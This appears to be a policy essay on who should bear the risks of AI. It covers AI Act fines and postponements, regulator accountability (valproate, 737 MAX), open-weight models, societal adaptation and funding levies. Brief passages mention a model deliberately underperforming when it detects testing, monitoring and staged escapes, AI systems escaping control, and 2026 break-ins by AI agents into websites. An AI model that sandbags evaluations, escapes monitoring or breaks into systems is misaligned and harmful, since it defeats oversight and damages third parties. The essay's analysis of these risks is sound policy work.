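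The maximum European fine is much higher, at 3 per cent of the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $67 billion a year, and 3 per cent of that is about $2 billion. A real fine could be far lower, because a fast-growing company may have had much less turnover the year before.

A fine for breaking a safety rule does not have to match the possible harm, because the regulator can impose it before any harm occurs. It only has to make breaking the rule unprofitable. If a developer saves $600 million by breaking the rule and has a one in two chance of being caught, a fine of more than $1.2 billion is enough. The European maximum in this example, $2 billion, would be large enough, even though it is only 2 per cent of the harm in a $100 billion disaster. If the chance is one in four, the fine would have to exceed $2.4 billion, which is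 above the maximum. Hiring more inspectors may therefore deter developers as effectively as raising the maximum fine. An order to withdraw a model from the European market could also cost a developer more than any fine, because the developer would lose revenue for as long as the order lasted.

### Whether anyone can prove an AI system safe

Regulators approve a medicine on evidence that its risks are acceptable for a stated use, because nobody can prove that it is completely safe. Prior approval of AI systems could use the same standard, which would address critics' objection that nobody can prove such a system safe. But a drug does not behave differently because it is in a trial, whereas an advanced model might detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. If no available test could rule this out, developers could not meet a duty to prove safety, and the duty would amount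 to a ban.

The developer could respond with a narrower claim. It may be unable to show that a model never deceives anyone, but able to show that the model could do little damage if kept offline and constantly monitored. That would justify a limited release, which the developer could expand as the evidence improved. A limited release would still delay benefits, so the approach makes most sense for models that might cause a catastrophe.

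### Paperwork and the advantage to large firms

A developer may also have poor safeguards despite excellent documents. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of serious safety problems. The same could happen under AI laws. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would check whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer that followed a weak framework would pass. The separate assessments would check whether the framework is adequate, but only for very large developers.

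Inspectors can learn more by testing safeguards than by reading about them. For example, a staged escape shows whether the monitor works and whether staff respond. But documents let an inspector or a court compare what a company promised with what it did. Kierans and colleagues write that American courts can use voluntary standards to decide whether a company was negligent, so even a voluntary framework may have legal consequences.

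Compliance also costs small companies proportionately more. A yearly bill of $20 million is 0.4 per cent of an annual revenue of $5 billion, but 40 per cent of one of $50 million. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring six-monthly assessments only from very large developers. Its yearly audit would apply to companies that have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so they can afford an auditor.

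The size thresholds create a different problem, because a small company can also build a dangerous model. The U.S. House of Representatives bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and would let officials raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, officials could not apply the rules to it unless Congress changed the law.

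## Making regulators answer for delay

A threshold that officials cannot lower and a safeguard that a developer never updates both go out of date, and the public bears the extra risk. Regulators can also expose the public to risk by acting late or by trusting a company's own tests. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated part of the aircraft's certification to Boeing. FAA managers also overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Good Morning America reports that the chairman of the congressional committee that investigated called the aircraft "compliant and not safe".

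### Why regulators wait

Unlike a developer, which may earn more money by postponing a safeguard, a regulator earns nothing by postponing a rule. It also seldom pays damages, so its officials respond mostly to blame, and people blame them for visible errors. If a regulator wrongly bans a useful hiring tool, the vendor complains the same day, but if it leaves a biased tool on the market, rejected applicants may never learn that software was involved. After a plane crash, by contrast, everyone can see that the regulator approved the plane. Regulators are therefore likely to be slow to act on scattered harms and strict after a disaster.

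Regulators also depend on companies for information. The Commission, for example, could not get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. An official who lacks evidence can always defend waiting for more, even if nobody is collecting it. In the United States, where the administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, there is often no regulator to blame for waiting.

### Europe's postponed duties

The AI Act sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Providers must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The first of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, postponed them.

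| Type of system | Original date | New date | Delay | People exposed in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit, insurance, education, policing and migration | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months | Job applicants, employees, borrowers, students, suspects, migrants |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months | Patients, children, people using lifts |

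Lawmakers said that technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were all late, and that keeping to the timetable would have made compliance much more expensive. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, as saying the delay was "not about backing down from the rules", and also mentions reports of lobbying by American and European technology companies.

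The explanation is true, but public bodies caused much of the problem. Member states should have named their authorities by August 2025, and the Commission should have published guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by February 2026. Those guidelines were still unfinished on 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). When the public bodies missed their deadlines, lawmakers postponed the companies' deadline, so the people in the last column of the table bear the risk for longer.

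The public has lost less protection than the 16-month delay to the EU AI Act suggests. Laws on privacy, discrimination and medical devices still apply, and a duty achieves little where no authority enforces it. Without standards, small companies might have spent heavily on lawyers without making their systems any safer. The EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection bodies, asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original timetable for some duties, such as transparency. This would have been a reasonable compromise, because a company hardly needs a technical standard to be open about the system it uses. Critics of the Act are also dissatisfied with the delay. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that "Brussels only bought (itself) more time".

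For some systems the delay could be permanent. A system that goes on sale before the new date is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. Suppose a company launched a hiring tool on 3 August 2026 that wrongly rejects 500 people a month, and that the duties would have prevented these errors. Under the original timetable, the company would have had to comply from the first day. Instead, the tool will have wrongly rejected 8,000 people by the time the duties begin in December 2027, and it will wrongly reject another 18,000 if the company then sells it unchanged for three more years. The exemption also discourages the company from redesigning the tool, even to make it safer.

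### Valproate

Sodium valproate is an effective epilepsy medicine that can harm a child in the womb. Britain licensed it in August 1972, although animal tests had already suggested a risk of birth defects. According to the Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review's *Sodium Valproate Timeline* (2020), the licence lasted one year, limited the drug to hospitals and specialist centres, and required reports on patients after six and ten months.

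This provisional approval was less careful than it looks. The manufacturer did not begin supplying the drug in Britain until March 1973, so the first report was due before sales began. The second was due after only about three months of sales, too short a time to follow even one pregnancy. Regulators issued a full licence in October 1974 on condition that material for doctors mentioned the animal results.

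In 1973 the regulators' advisers also discussed whether to require warnings for epilepsy drugs in general. The main committee considered the evidence inconclusive and worried about causing "fruitless anxiety". A subcommittee wanted to warn doctors but keep the statement off package inserts, "so that there would be no danger of patients seeing it". The advisers had good reason to avoid panic, because a woman who suddenly stops taking an epilepsy drug can have a fatal seizure. But a woman who knew about the risk could have discussed other treatments with her doctor before becoming pregnant.

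Later research found that about 10 per cent of children exposed to valproate in the womb have physical malformations, compared with a norm of 2 per cent, and that 30 to 40 per cent develop serious neurodevelopmental disorders. The Week's *Mums v Big Pharma* reports these figures, an estimate that the drug harmed 20,000 babies in the UK, and the fact that some packaging carried no warning until 2016. In 2017 the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, conceded in *Valproate and developmental disorders* that its measures so far had not had a significant effect. In 2018, 46 years after the drug was first licensed, it stopped doctors from prescribing valproate to women who could become pregnant unless the women joined a pregnancy prevention programme. Some women still took the drug while pregnant after that, according to the MHRA's *Valproate report review and expert advice*.

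The French record shows the regulator's part more clearly, because the manufacturer, Sanofi, had asked to strengthen the warnings. The Cour administrative d'appel de Paris (2025), an appeal court that hears claims against the state, found that Sanofi proposed in December 2004 that the patient leaflet mention malformations and possible developmental problems. The French regulator took more than a year to refuse, then refused similar requests made in October 2008 and March 2009. It changed the leaflet in 2010. Its policy had been to describe pregnancy risks in a leaflet only if doctors were forbidden to prescribe the drug during pregnancy. For other drugs, the leaflet told women to ask their doctor.

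Regulators in both countries worried about causing alarm, which people would have noticed and blamed on them. They had less to fear from staying quiet, because the children's difficulties often appeared years later and could have had other causes. The early evidence was also uncertain. The full British licence ran for five years, and French authorisations came up for renewal every five years, but these deadlines did not ensure that warnings to patients kept up with the evidence.

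### Deadlines for the regulator

A fixed review date gives a regulator an occasion to reconsider a decision, but the five-year renewals of valproate show that it does not guarantee a better one. The date must also leave enough time for evidence to appear, which the reporting dates in Britain's first valproate licence did not. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The European Union regulation that postponed the high-risk duties refers to this review and also bans systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. In California, SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which developers the law covers. Under both laws, changing the main rules still usually takes new legislation.

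A default rule decides what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. In France, a company could change a medicine's leaflet if the drug agency had not responded within 90 days. The agency argued that Sanofi should have used this rule, but the court disagreed because the rule did not cover information that the leaflet had to take from the drug's approved summary. That information included side effects, so the default excluded the most important warnings.

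The Commission originally wanted the AI Act's high-risk duties to begin 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than a set date, according to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standards are still missing. This favours the public, but lawmakers can postpone the dates again. Another postponement might be harder to justify if the law delayed only the duties that depend on standards and let simple ones, such as registering a system, begin on time.

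### Published reasons and outside investigators

The AI Office alone supervises some systems, including many that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. If a national authority asks the office to act on one of these, the office has four months to reply that it will act or explain why it won't. The office must publish its decisions on breaches and on companies' binding commitments, but it need not publish a refusal to open a case, so the people affected may never see the reasons.

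Requiring a government to explain itself may achieve little if it faces no penalty for not answering. In 2024 Henrietta Hughes, the patient safety commissioner for England, recommended compensation for people harmed by valproate, with interim payments starting in 2025. In 2026 she used a statutory power to demand information from the prime minister's office by 16 July, according to LBC's *Commissioner calls for action for victims of mesh and sodium valproate scandals*. By November the government had not formally responded to her report or said when it would decide on compensation, according to Nation.Cymru's *Wales presses UK Government for decision on compensation for valproate victims*.

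An independent investigator can uncover what a regulator would prefer not to explain. The US National Transportation Safety Board is separate from the FAA and can criticise its decisions. It cannot force the FAA to follow its recommendations, but the transport department must respond to them within 90 days, and ignoring them can be embarrassing. In 2019 the board criticised assumptions about pilots' reactions that had helped the 737 MAX win approval.

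Neither the AI Act nor the California and New York laws create a similar body for AI. If a rule that the Commission was late to enforce could have prevented an accident, the Commission might end up investigating the consequences of its own delay. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was no substitute, because it depended on OpenAI's cooperation and did not examine regulators.

### Courts and compensation

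A court can sometimes order a regulator to act. An EU law on pest-control and disinfectant products gave the Commission until December 2013 to set criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline and Sweden sued. In 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law, and the Commission adopted the criteria in 2017. A member state could try to bring a similar case over a binding deadline in the AI Act, but a rejected job applicant would rarely have the right to do so. By contrast, a company that the AI Office fines can ask the Court of Justice to reduce or cancel the fine, so it is easier to challenge the office for being too harsh than for doing nothing.

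Victims can also seek damages from the state. In the valproate case, the lower court held the French state responsible for only 40 per cent of one family's losses and attributed the rest to Sanofi and the mother's doctors. The appeal court raised the state's share to 100 per cent because it found no fault by Sanofi or the doctors in that family's case. It held that the state was liable for any fault by the medicines regulator that directly caused the harm. French courts are more lenient towards bank supervisors, for whose mistakes the state is liable only if they amount to gross fault. It is unclear which test the courts would apply to an AI regulator.

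In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, except over a "discretionary function", meaning a choice that involves policy judgement. The exception covers even bad choices. In 1984 the Supreme Court rejected claims over a fire on a Boeing 707 that killed 123 people, because the exception covered officials' decision to rely mainly on the manufacturer's own checks and inspect only some of its work. But in 1988 the court allowed a claim that officials had licensed a polio vaccine without receiving test data that the rules required.

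Victims have a much better chance of winning damages from a regulator if an official ignored a specific duty than if the official chose not to use an optional power. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a dangerous model but would not require it, so victims would probably have no claim if the Secretary did nothing. None of the AI laws in force in Europe, California or New York creates a special right to damages from a regulator. Even where victims can sue, taxpayers pay the damages, so liability compensates people more reliably than it changes how officials behave.

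### Whether accountability makes regulators worse

Deadlines can make regulators rash. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before the US drug regulator's target dates were more likely to cause safety problems later, though the regulator's staff disputed the analysis. Another example is the pesticide chlorpyrifos, which campaigners asked the US Environmental Protection Agency to ban on food in 2007. In 2021, after years of delay, a court gave the agency 60 days to act, and the agency ended all food uses. Two years later another court overturned that decision because the agency had not properly considered a partial ban. A deadline set earlier would have given the agency more time to consider one.

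Liability can make regulators overcautious for the same reason it can make developers so. A regulator that must pay for harm it failed to prevent, but not for benefits that users lose, may withdraw systems that do more good than harm. The French ruling carries less of this risk, because a more accurate leaflet does not take a medicine away from anyone. Liability therefore makes more sense when a regulator withholds a warning or ignores a specific duty than when it makes a difficult judgement about whether to allow a system on sale.

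A deadline for publishing a decision and its reasons is also safer than a deadline for approving a product. A regulator that isn't ready to approve a product can meet a publication deadline by keeping temporary limits in place and explaining what evidence is missing and who will collect it. That would have been useful in 1974, when British regulators gave valproate a full licence with almost no data on human pregnancies.

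## The case for society carrying part of the burden

Even a regulator that always acted on time could only make developers do what is in their power. A developer cannot install updates on a hospital's computers, and it never sees who orders DNA from a laboratory supplier. Anyone who argues that developers should carry the whole risk has to account for these limits, for models that developers no longer control, and for the benefits other people get from early access.

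### Repairing the target instead of the model

In a hypothetical example, water utilities share a control program with a security flaw, and 20 AI models can help an attacker exploit it. A filter that blocks requests for this help costs each developer $1 million a year, or $20 million a year in total. If one developer omits the filter, attackers will use that developer's model. Repairing the program and installing the repair everywhere costs $5 million once and stops attackers whichever model they use. This makes the utilities and their software supplier the cheapest cost avoiders.

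If there are many flaws, however, filters may cost far less than repairs. Repairing 1,000 flaws at $5 million each would cost $5 billion, while the same filters might block attacks on all of them for $20 million a year. But the filters cover only one model, while a repaired target is protected whichever model an attacker uses. Saeri and colleagues conclude from their expert survey that, for the most severe harms, deployers and users would act too late or on too small a scale.

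Screening DNA orders is the best case for acting downstream, because relatively few companies make DNA for customers. Each can compare a requested sequence with known hazards and check who is ordering it. This would stop someone planning a poisoning, whether they had learned from an AI model or a textbook. Some laboratories now own machines that make DNA on the spot, so Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) calls for governments to require screening by the makers of those machines too.

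### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) provide a framework for such measures in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They trace a harm from the development of an AI system, through its spread, to a dangerous use, an initial harm and the wider damage that follows. Most safeguards work on the first two steps. Adaptation means reducing harm at the later steps, without changing which systems exist or who has them. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly, defence keeps it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds.

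| Threat | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to write phishing emails and steal an arms maker's designs | The company hides its staff's contact details | It trains staff to spot the emails and lets few of them open secret files | It keeps false designs among the real ones |
| Terrorists use AI to attack a power grid | Governments cooperate to catch and prosecute attackers | Engineers use AI to find and repair flaws first | Hospitals keep backup power, and a scheme compensates victims |
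| Campaigners use AI to deceive voters | Governments make election interference a crime | Platforms label AI-made content | In extreme cases, officials rerun the election |

Part of the argument is that models get harder to control as they get cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A government that relied on controlling models would have to supervise smaller and smaller developers. Controls also block good uses, since a model that refuses questions about viruses hinders students and vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to safeguards, and they still ask companies to test their models and release them in stages.

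Later researchers have tried to measure how well prepared a society is. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) sets out indicators of preparedness and tries them on Australia. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the indicators to companies that deploy agents and tries them on Microsoft's public documents. Such documents can show that a company offers its customers monitoring tools, but not that the tools prevent harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence that most of these defences work against AI risks, so the case for them still rests largely on experience with other dangers.

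Simons and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that talk of "resilience" can pass responsibility to people downstream, who then have to adjust to whatever developers release. The framework is open to this objection because it identifies who could act but not who should pay.

### Models that nobody can recall

The Chinese developer Moonshot introduced its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 24 October 2026, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports, and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot had removed hacking-related data from the training material. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own hacking test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without such measures, but it still beat its predecessor.

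Moonshot cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them, and suing may not help either. A victim in Ohio could win damages from a developer in Beijing but collect nothing if the company had no assets in the United States and Chinese courts refused to enforce the judgment.

Open models also limit what rules for other developers can achieve. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Suppose a safeguard on a closed American model prevents $100 million of expected harm a month. If attackers can download an equally capable model after six months, the safeguard prevents $600 million of harm over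 those six months. After that, it prevents very little, and only defences at the targets help.

This is a good reason to build those defences, but a weaker reason to excuse developers. A company that publishes a model's weights has chosen to give up control, and excusing it for lacking control would reward that choice. The European Union's product liability rule on missing updates has this weakness because it applies only while the manufacturer controls the product.

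A court could instead ask whether the developer took enough care before publishing. One useful precaution is removing harmful examples from the training data, which can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Moonshot removed such data, though its score shows how much ability remained.

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would push hacking ability beyond what already exists anywhere. Developers often reason this way, asking how much risk a release adds to the risk from models already available. The report warns that small additions can compound. If each of ten releases raised the chance of a serious attack by 5 per cent over its previous level, the chance would end up 63 per cent higher, though no single developer had added much.

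Victims can also sue companies that bring a foreign model to market at home, such as an American deployer that builds a product on Kimi. In the European Union, they can claim against the importer of a defective product whose manufacturer is abroad. But if a criminal downloads the weights and disappears, there is no deployer or importer to sue, and the victim bears the loss unless an insurer or a public fund pays.

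### AI as a normal technology

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists associated with Princeton University, describe AI as a "normal technology". They expect its economic effects to arrive slowly, because companies need years to build products and reorganise work around it. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they concede that slow adoption does not make AI safe, because attackers can use it without reorganising anything first. Their view of misuse depends on whether defenders gain at least as much from AI as attackers do.

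Supporters' best evidence comes from computer security. For years, free programs have been able to find software flaws at a scale no person could match. Attackers could use these programs too, but software makers had better access to their own systems and used the programs to find and fix flaws, so governments did not have to ban anything. The US government did try to restrict encryption because it feared that encryption would help criminals. Had it succeeded, it would have held back a technology that online banking now depends on.

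Kapoor and Narayanan call measures "extraordinary" only if they act on predicted harm, restrict people who are not directly responsible for it, or bypass normal democratic procedures. They think licensing of AI models would tend to expand, because a government trying to keep a capability out of circulation would have to restrict open models and then access to hosted ones. They also write that strengthening society's defences imposes no costs on AI companies. That is an advantage if the companies are not to blame, but somebody still has to pay for the defences. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and that governments have done too little about it.

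Helen Toner, a policy researcher, reaches a similar position but puts a time limit on it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she calls the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies can prepare during this period because they know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner would lengthen it with better forecasts and with delays before open release, but considers an indefinite ban unworkable and invasive.

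A buffer of about six months is long enough for only some defences. A software maker can repair many flaws during a head start, as Mozilla did with Firefox. But Anthropic warns in its framework that disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build. If a water company needs three years to replace old equipment, it has to start about two and a half years before the dangerous model exists. Developers' safeguards can provide a few months, but those months help little if nobody has begun the slow work by then.

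The 2026 break-ins expose a different gap, because no criminal misused a model in those cases. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would protect people from AI systems that escape human control, and Anthropic calls its own ideas for that problem less mature. Downstream defences helped Hugging Face, but the volunteers who ran small wikis had none, and the developers could have prevented the trouble at its source.

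### Whether strict control concentrates power

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, makes a political argument against controlling models. He says nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm. A government that demanded such a guarantee would have to limit the public to a narrow, supervised service, while people inside a few companies kept the full model. Those people could use it to build better models faster than anyone else, and a licensing board would decide who could join them. Howard argues that criminals and hostile states would steal the models anyway. He would instead regulate risky uses, make those most responsible for them liable, and protect sensitive equipment such as DNA printers.

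The worry about power is widely shared. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues estimated an 18 per cent chance that AI-driven concentration of power would cause a catastrophe within five years if policies stay as they are, and ranked it among the five most severe risks. Open models have also stayed closer to the frontier than a strict licensing system would have allowed. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed the best closed models in overall ability by an average of four months since January 2026. They can also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when Claude refused to help it.

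The 2026 break-ins happened during testing and training, which undermines one of Howard's premises, that developing a model cannot itself be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Regulating only how customers use AI would not have protected the victims.

The argument is also stronger against licences than against making developers pay damages, because a developer that owes damages can still publish its model, though it may be less willing to. Toner also points out that showing a ban would fail does not protect anyone from the attacks it was meant to prevent.

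### Consent and a share of the gains

Society may also have reason to share the risk because it shares the benefits. In the earlier example, an early release brought society a net gain of $100 million, but how the parties divide the $1 billion of expected harm determines whether the release happens and who ends up better off.

| Who covers the $1 billion | Developer's result from early release | Users' result | Third parties' result | Would the developer release early? |
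|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | +$600 million | +$500 million | −$1 billion | Yes |
| Developer alone | −$400 million | +$500 million | $0 | No |
| Developer $590 million, users $410 million | +$10 million | +$90 million | $0 | Yes |

This is the strongest economic argument for sharing the cost, because sharing avoids the over-deterrence that full liability can cause. Nobody loses on average under the last arrangement. But the argument only justifies asking users to contribute, since they gain from the early release. It doesn't justify leaving victims with a loss, since they may gain nothing. General taxpayers should contribute only to the extent that they benefit.

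The form of the users' contribution also affects the developer's incentive to prevent harm. If users paid 41 per cent of the cost of any harm, the developer would save only 59 cents for each dollar of harm it prevented. If they instead paid a fixed $410 million and the developer remained liable for all harm, it would save the full dollar. Either way, someone must estimate the users' benefit, and the developer would have an incentive to exaggerate it.

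Users choose to use a product, but the Massachusetts schoolteacher whose chemistry wiki attracted OpenAI's agents made no such choice. A legislature can accept a risk on its citizens' behalf, and Kapoor and Narayanan rightly want restrictions on AI to go through democratic procedures. Decisions to impose the risk should go through them too, yet no legislature voted to allow agents on that wiki. A national vote also cannot accept the risk for people abroad. Germans and Australians had no say in the American rules that applied to OpenAI's tests.

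Compensation can make a risk fairer when people haven't consented to it. American vaccine law takes this approach. Almost everyone benefits from widespread vaccination, but a few people suffer serious injuries. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents pays for a fund that compensates the injured without requiring proof that the manufacturer was careless. Third parties harmed by AI have no comparable fund.

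Some proposals would give the public a larger share of the profits. An article from the LPE Project, a group of law and political economy scholars, calls for public part-ownership of AI companies, partly as a return for the data and labour the companies took without consent. A US House bill would tax AI companies on their revenue or on tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the money would pay for jobs if AI caused mass unemployment. Either plan might make the public's overall bargain with AI companies fairer, but neither is designed to repair a hacked company's servers or prevent another attack.

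### Who pays for the defences

Companies and people who protect themselves rarely receive the whole benefit. A utility that repairs its systems also protects the homes and hospitals that depend on it, so it may spend too little if nobody helps. Governments and industry have offered money to help, but the sums are small by the standards of AI companies.

| Fund or proposal | Size | Who pays | Status |
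|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants | More than $130 million | OpenAI's non-profit | Being finalised when announced |
| Cyber defence for small and medium-sized British businesses | £90 million | Taxpayers | Announced |
| AI Security Institute grants | Up to £4 million | Taxpayers | Awarded |
| Societal Resilience Fund | $2 million | Microsoft and OpenAI | Set up |
| Matching credits for AI-assisted cyber defence in the United States | $500 million, once | Taxpayers | Proposed |

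The UK Government announced the £90 million while asking AI companies to help with national cyber defence. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, proposed the American credits. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation also plans to spend $25 billion, but that covers medical research as well as resilience, and there is no figure for defences alone. The foundation decides what to support, so a hospital it turns down has no claim on the money.

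In its framework, Anthropic asks governments to fund much more, including engineers for water utilities, school districts and regional hospitals that cannot afford their own. It suggests that an industry fund could pay for independent evaluators but proposes no levy on developers for these wider defences. The company has a fair argument that taxpayers should pay part of the cost, since better disease detection also helps against natural outbreaks. The case is weaker for making them pay for all the extra protection that people need because of AI.

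One group can run a defence while another pays for it. *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) borrows an idea from a Vermont law that charges large fossil-fuel companies for the state's climate change costs. If AI caused more cyberattacks, developers would pay a share of what the public spent on recovery. Kevin Frazier, the law fellow who warned that state liability rules would crush small developers, admits that dividing the bill fairly would be difficult. He hoped it would help that a handful of companies made the leading models. Open models have since made the division harder, because investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

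A levy collected in advance would avoid that problem, and nobody would have to prove that a particular model caused a particular attack. IPS Journal compares such taxes to the US petrol tax that pays for highways, and lists AI safety research among the possible uses. Another proposal, published by TaxProf Blog (2025), would fund public safety from tax penalties on companies that break safety rules. It would raise the least money when companies complied, even if attackers were using foreign models.

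At Anthropic's current rate of revenue, a 1 per cent levy would raise about $670 million a year from that company alone, more than the one-off American proposal. Developers would probably pass some of the cost on to customers, which is reasonable because customers benefit from AI. The levy would miss a foreign developer that gives its model away. A government could charge companies that host the model within its borders, but not people who run it on their own computers.

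Like a fixed insurance premium, a flat levy would give developers no reason to add safeguards, so they must also remain liable for damages. If paying the levy excused them from damages, they could buy immunity, and at a low price for a company whose next model might carry $1 billion of expected harm.

The $670 million would also pay for only about 2,700 security engineers at $250,000 each. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, so each engineer would have to look after about 19 of them, even if schools and hospitals got none.
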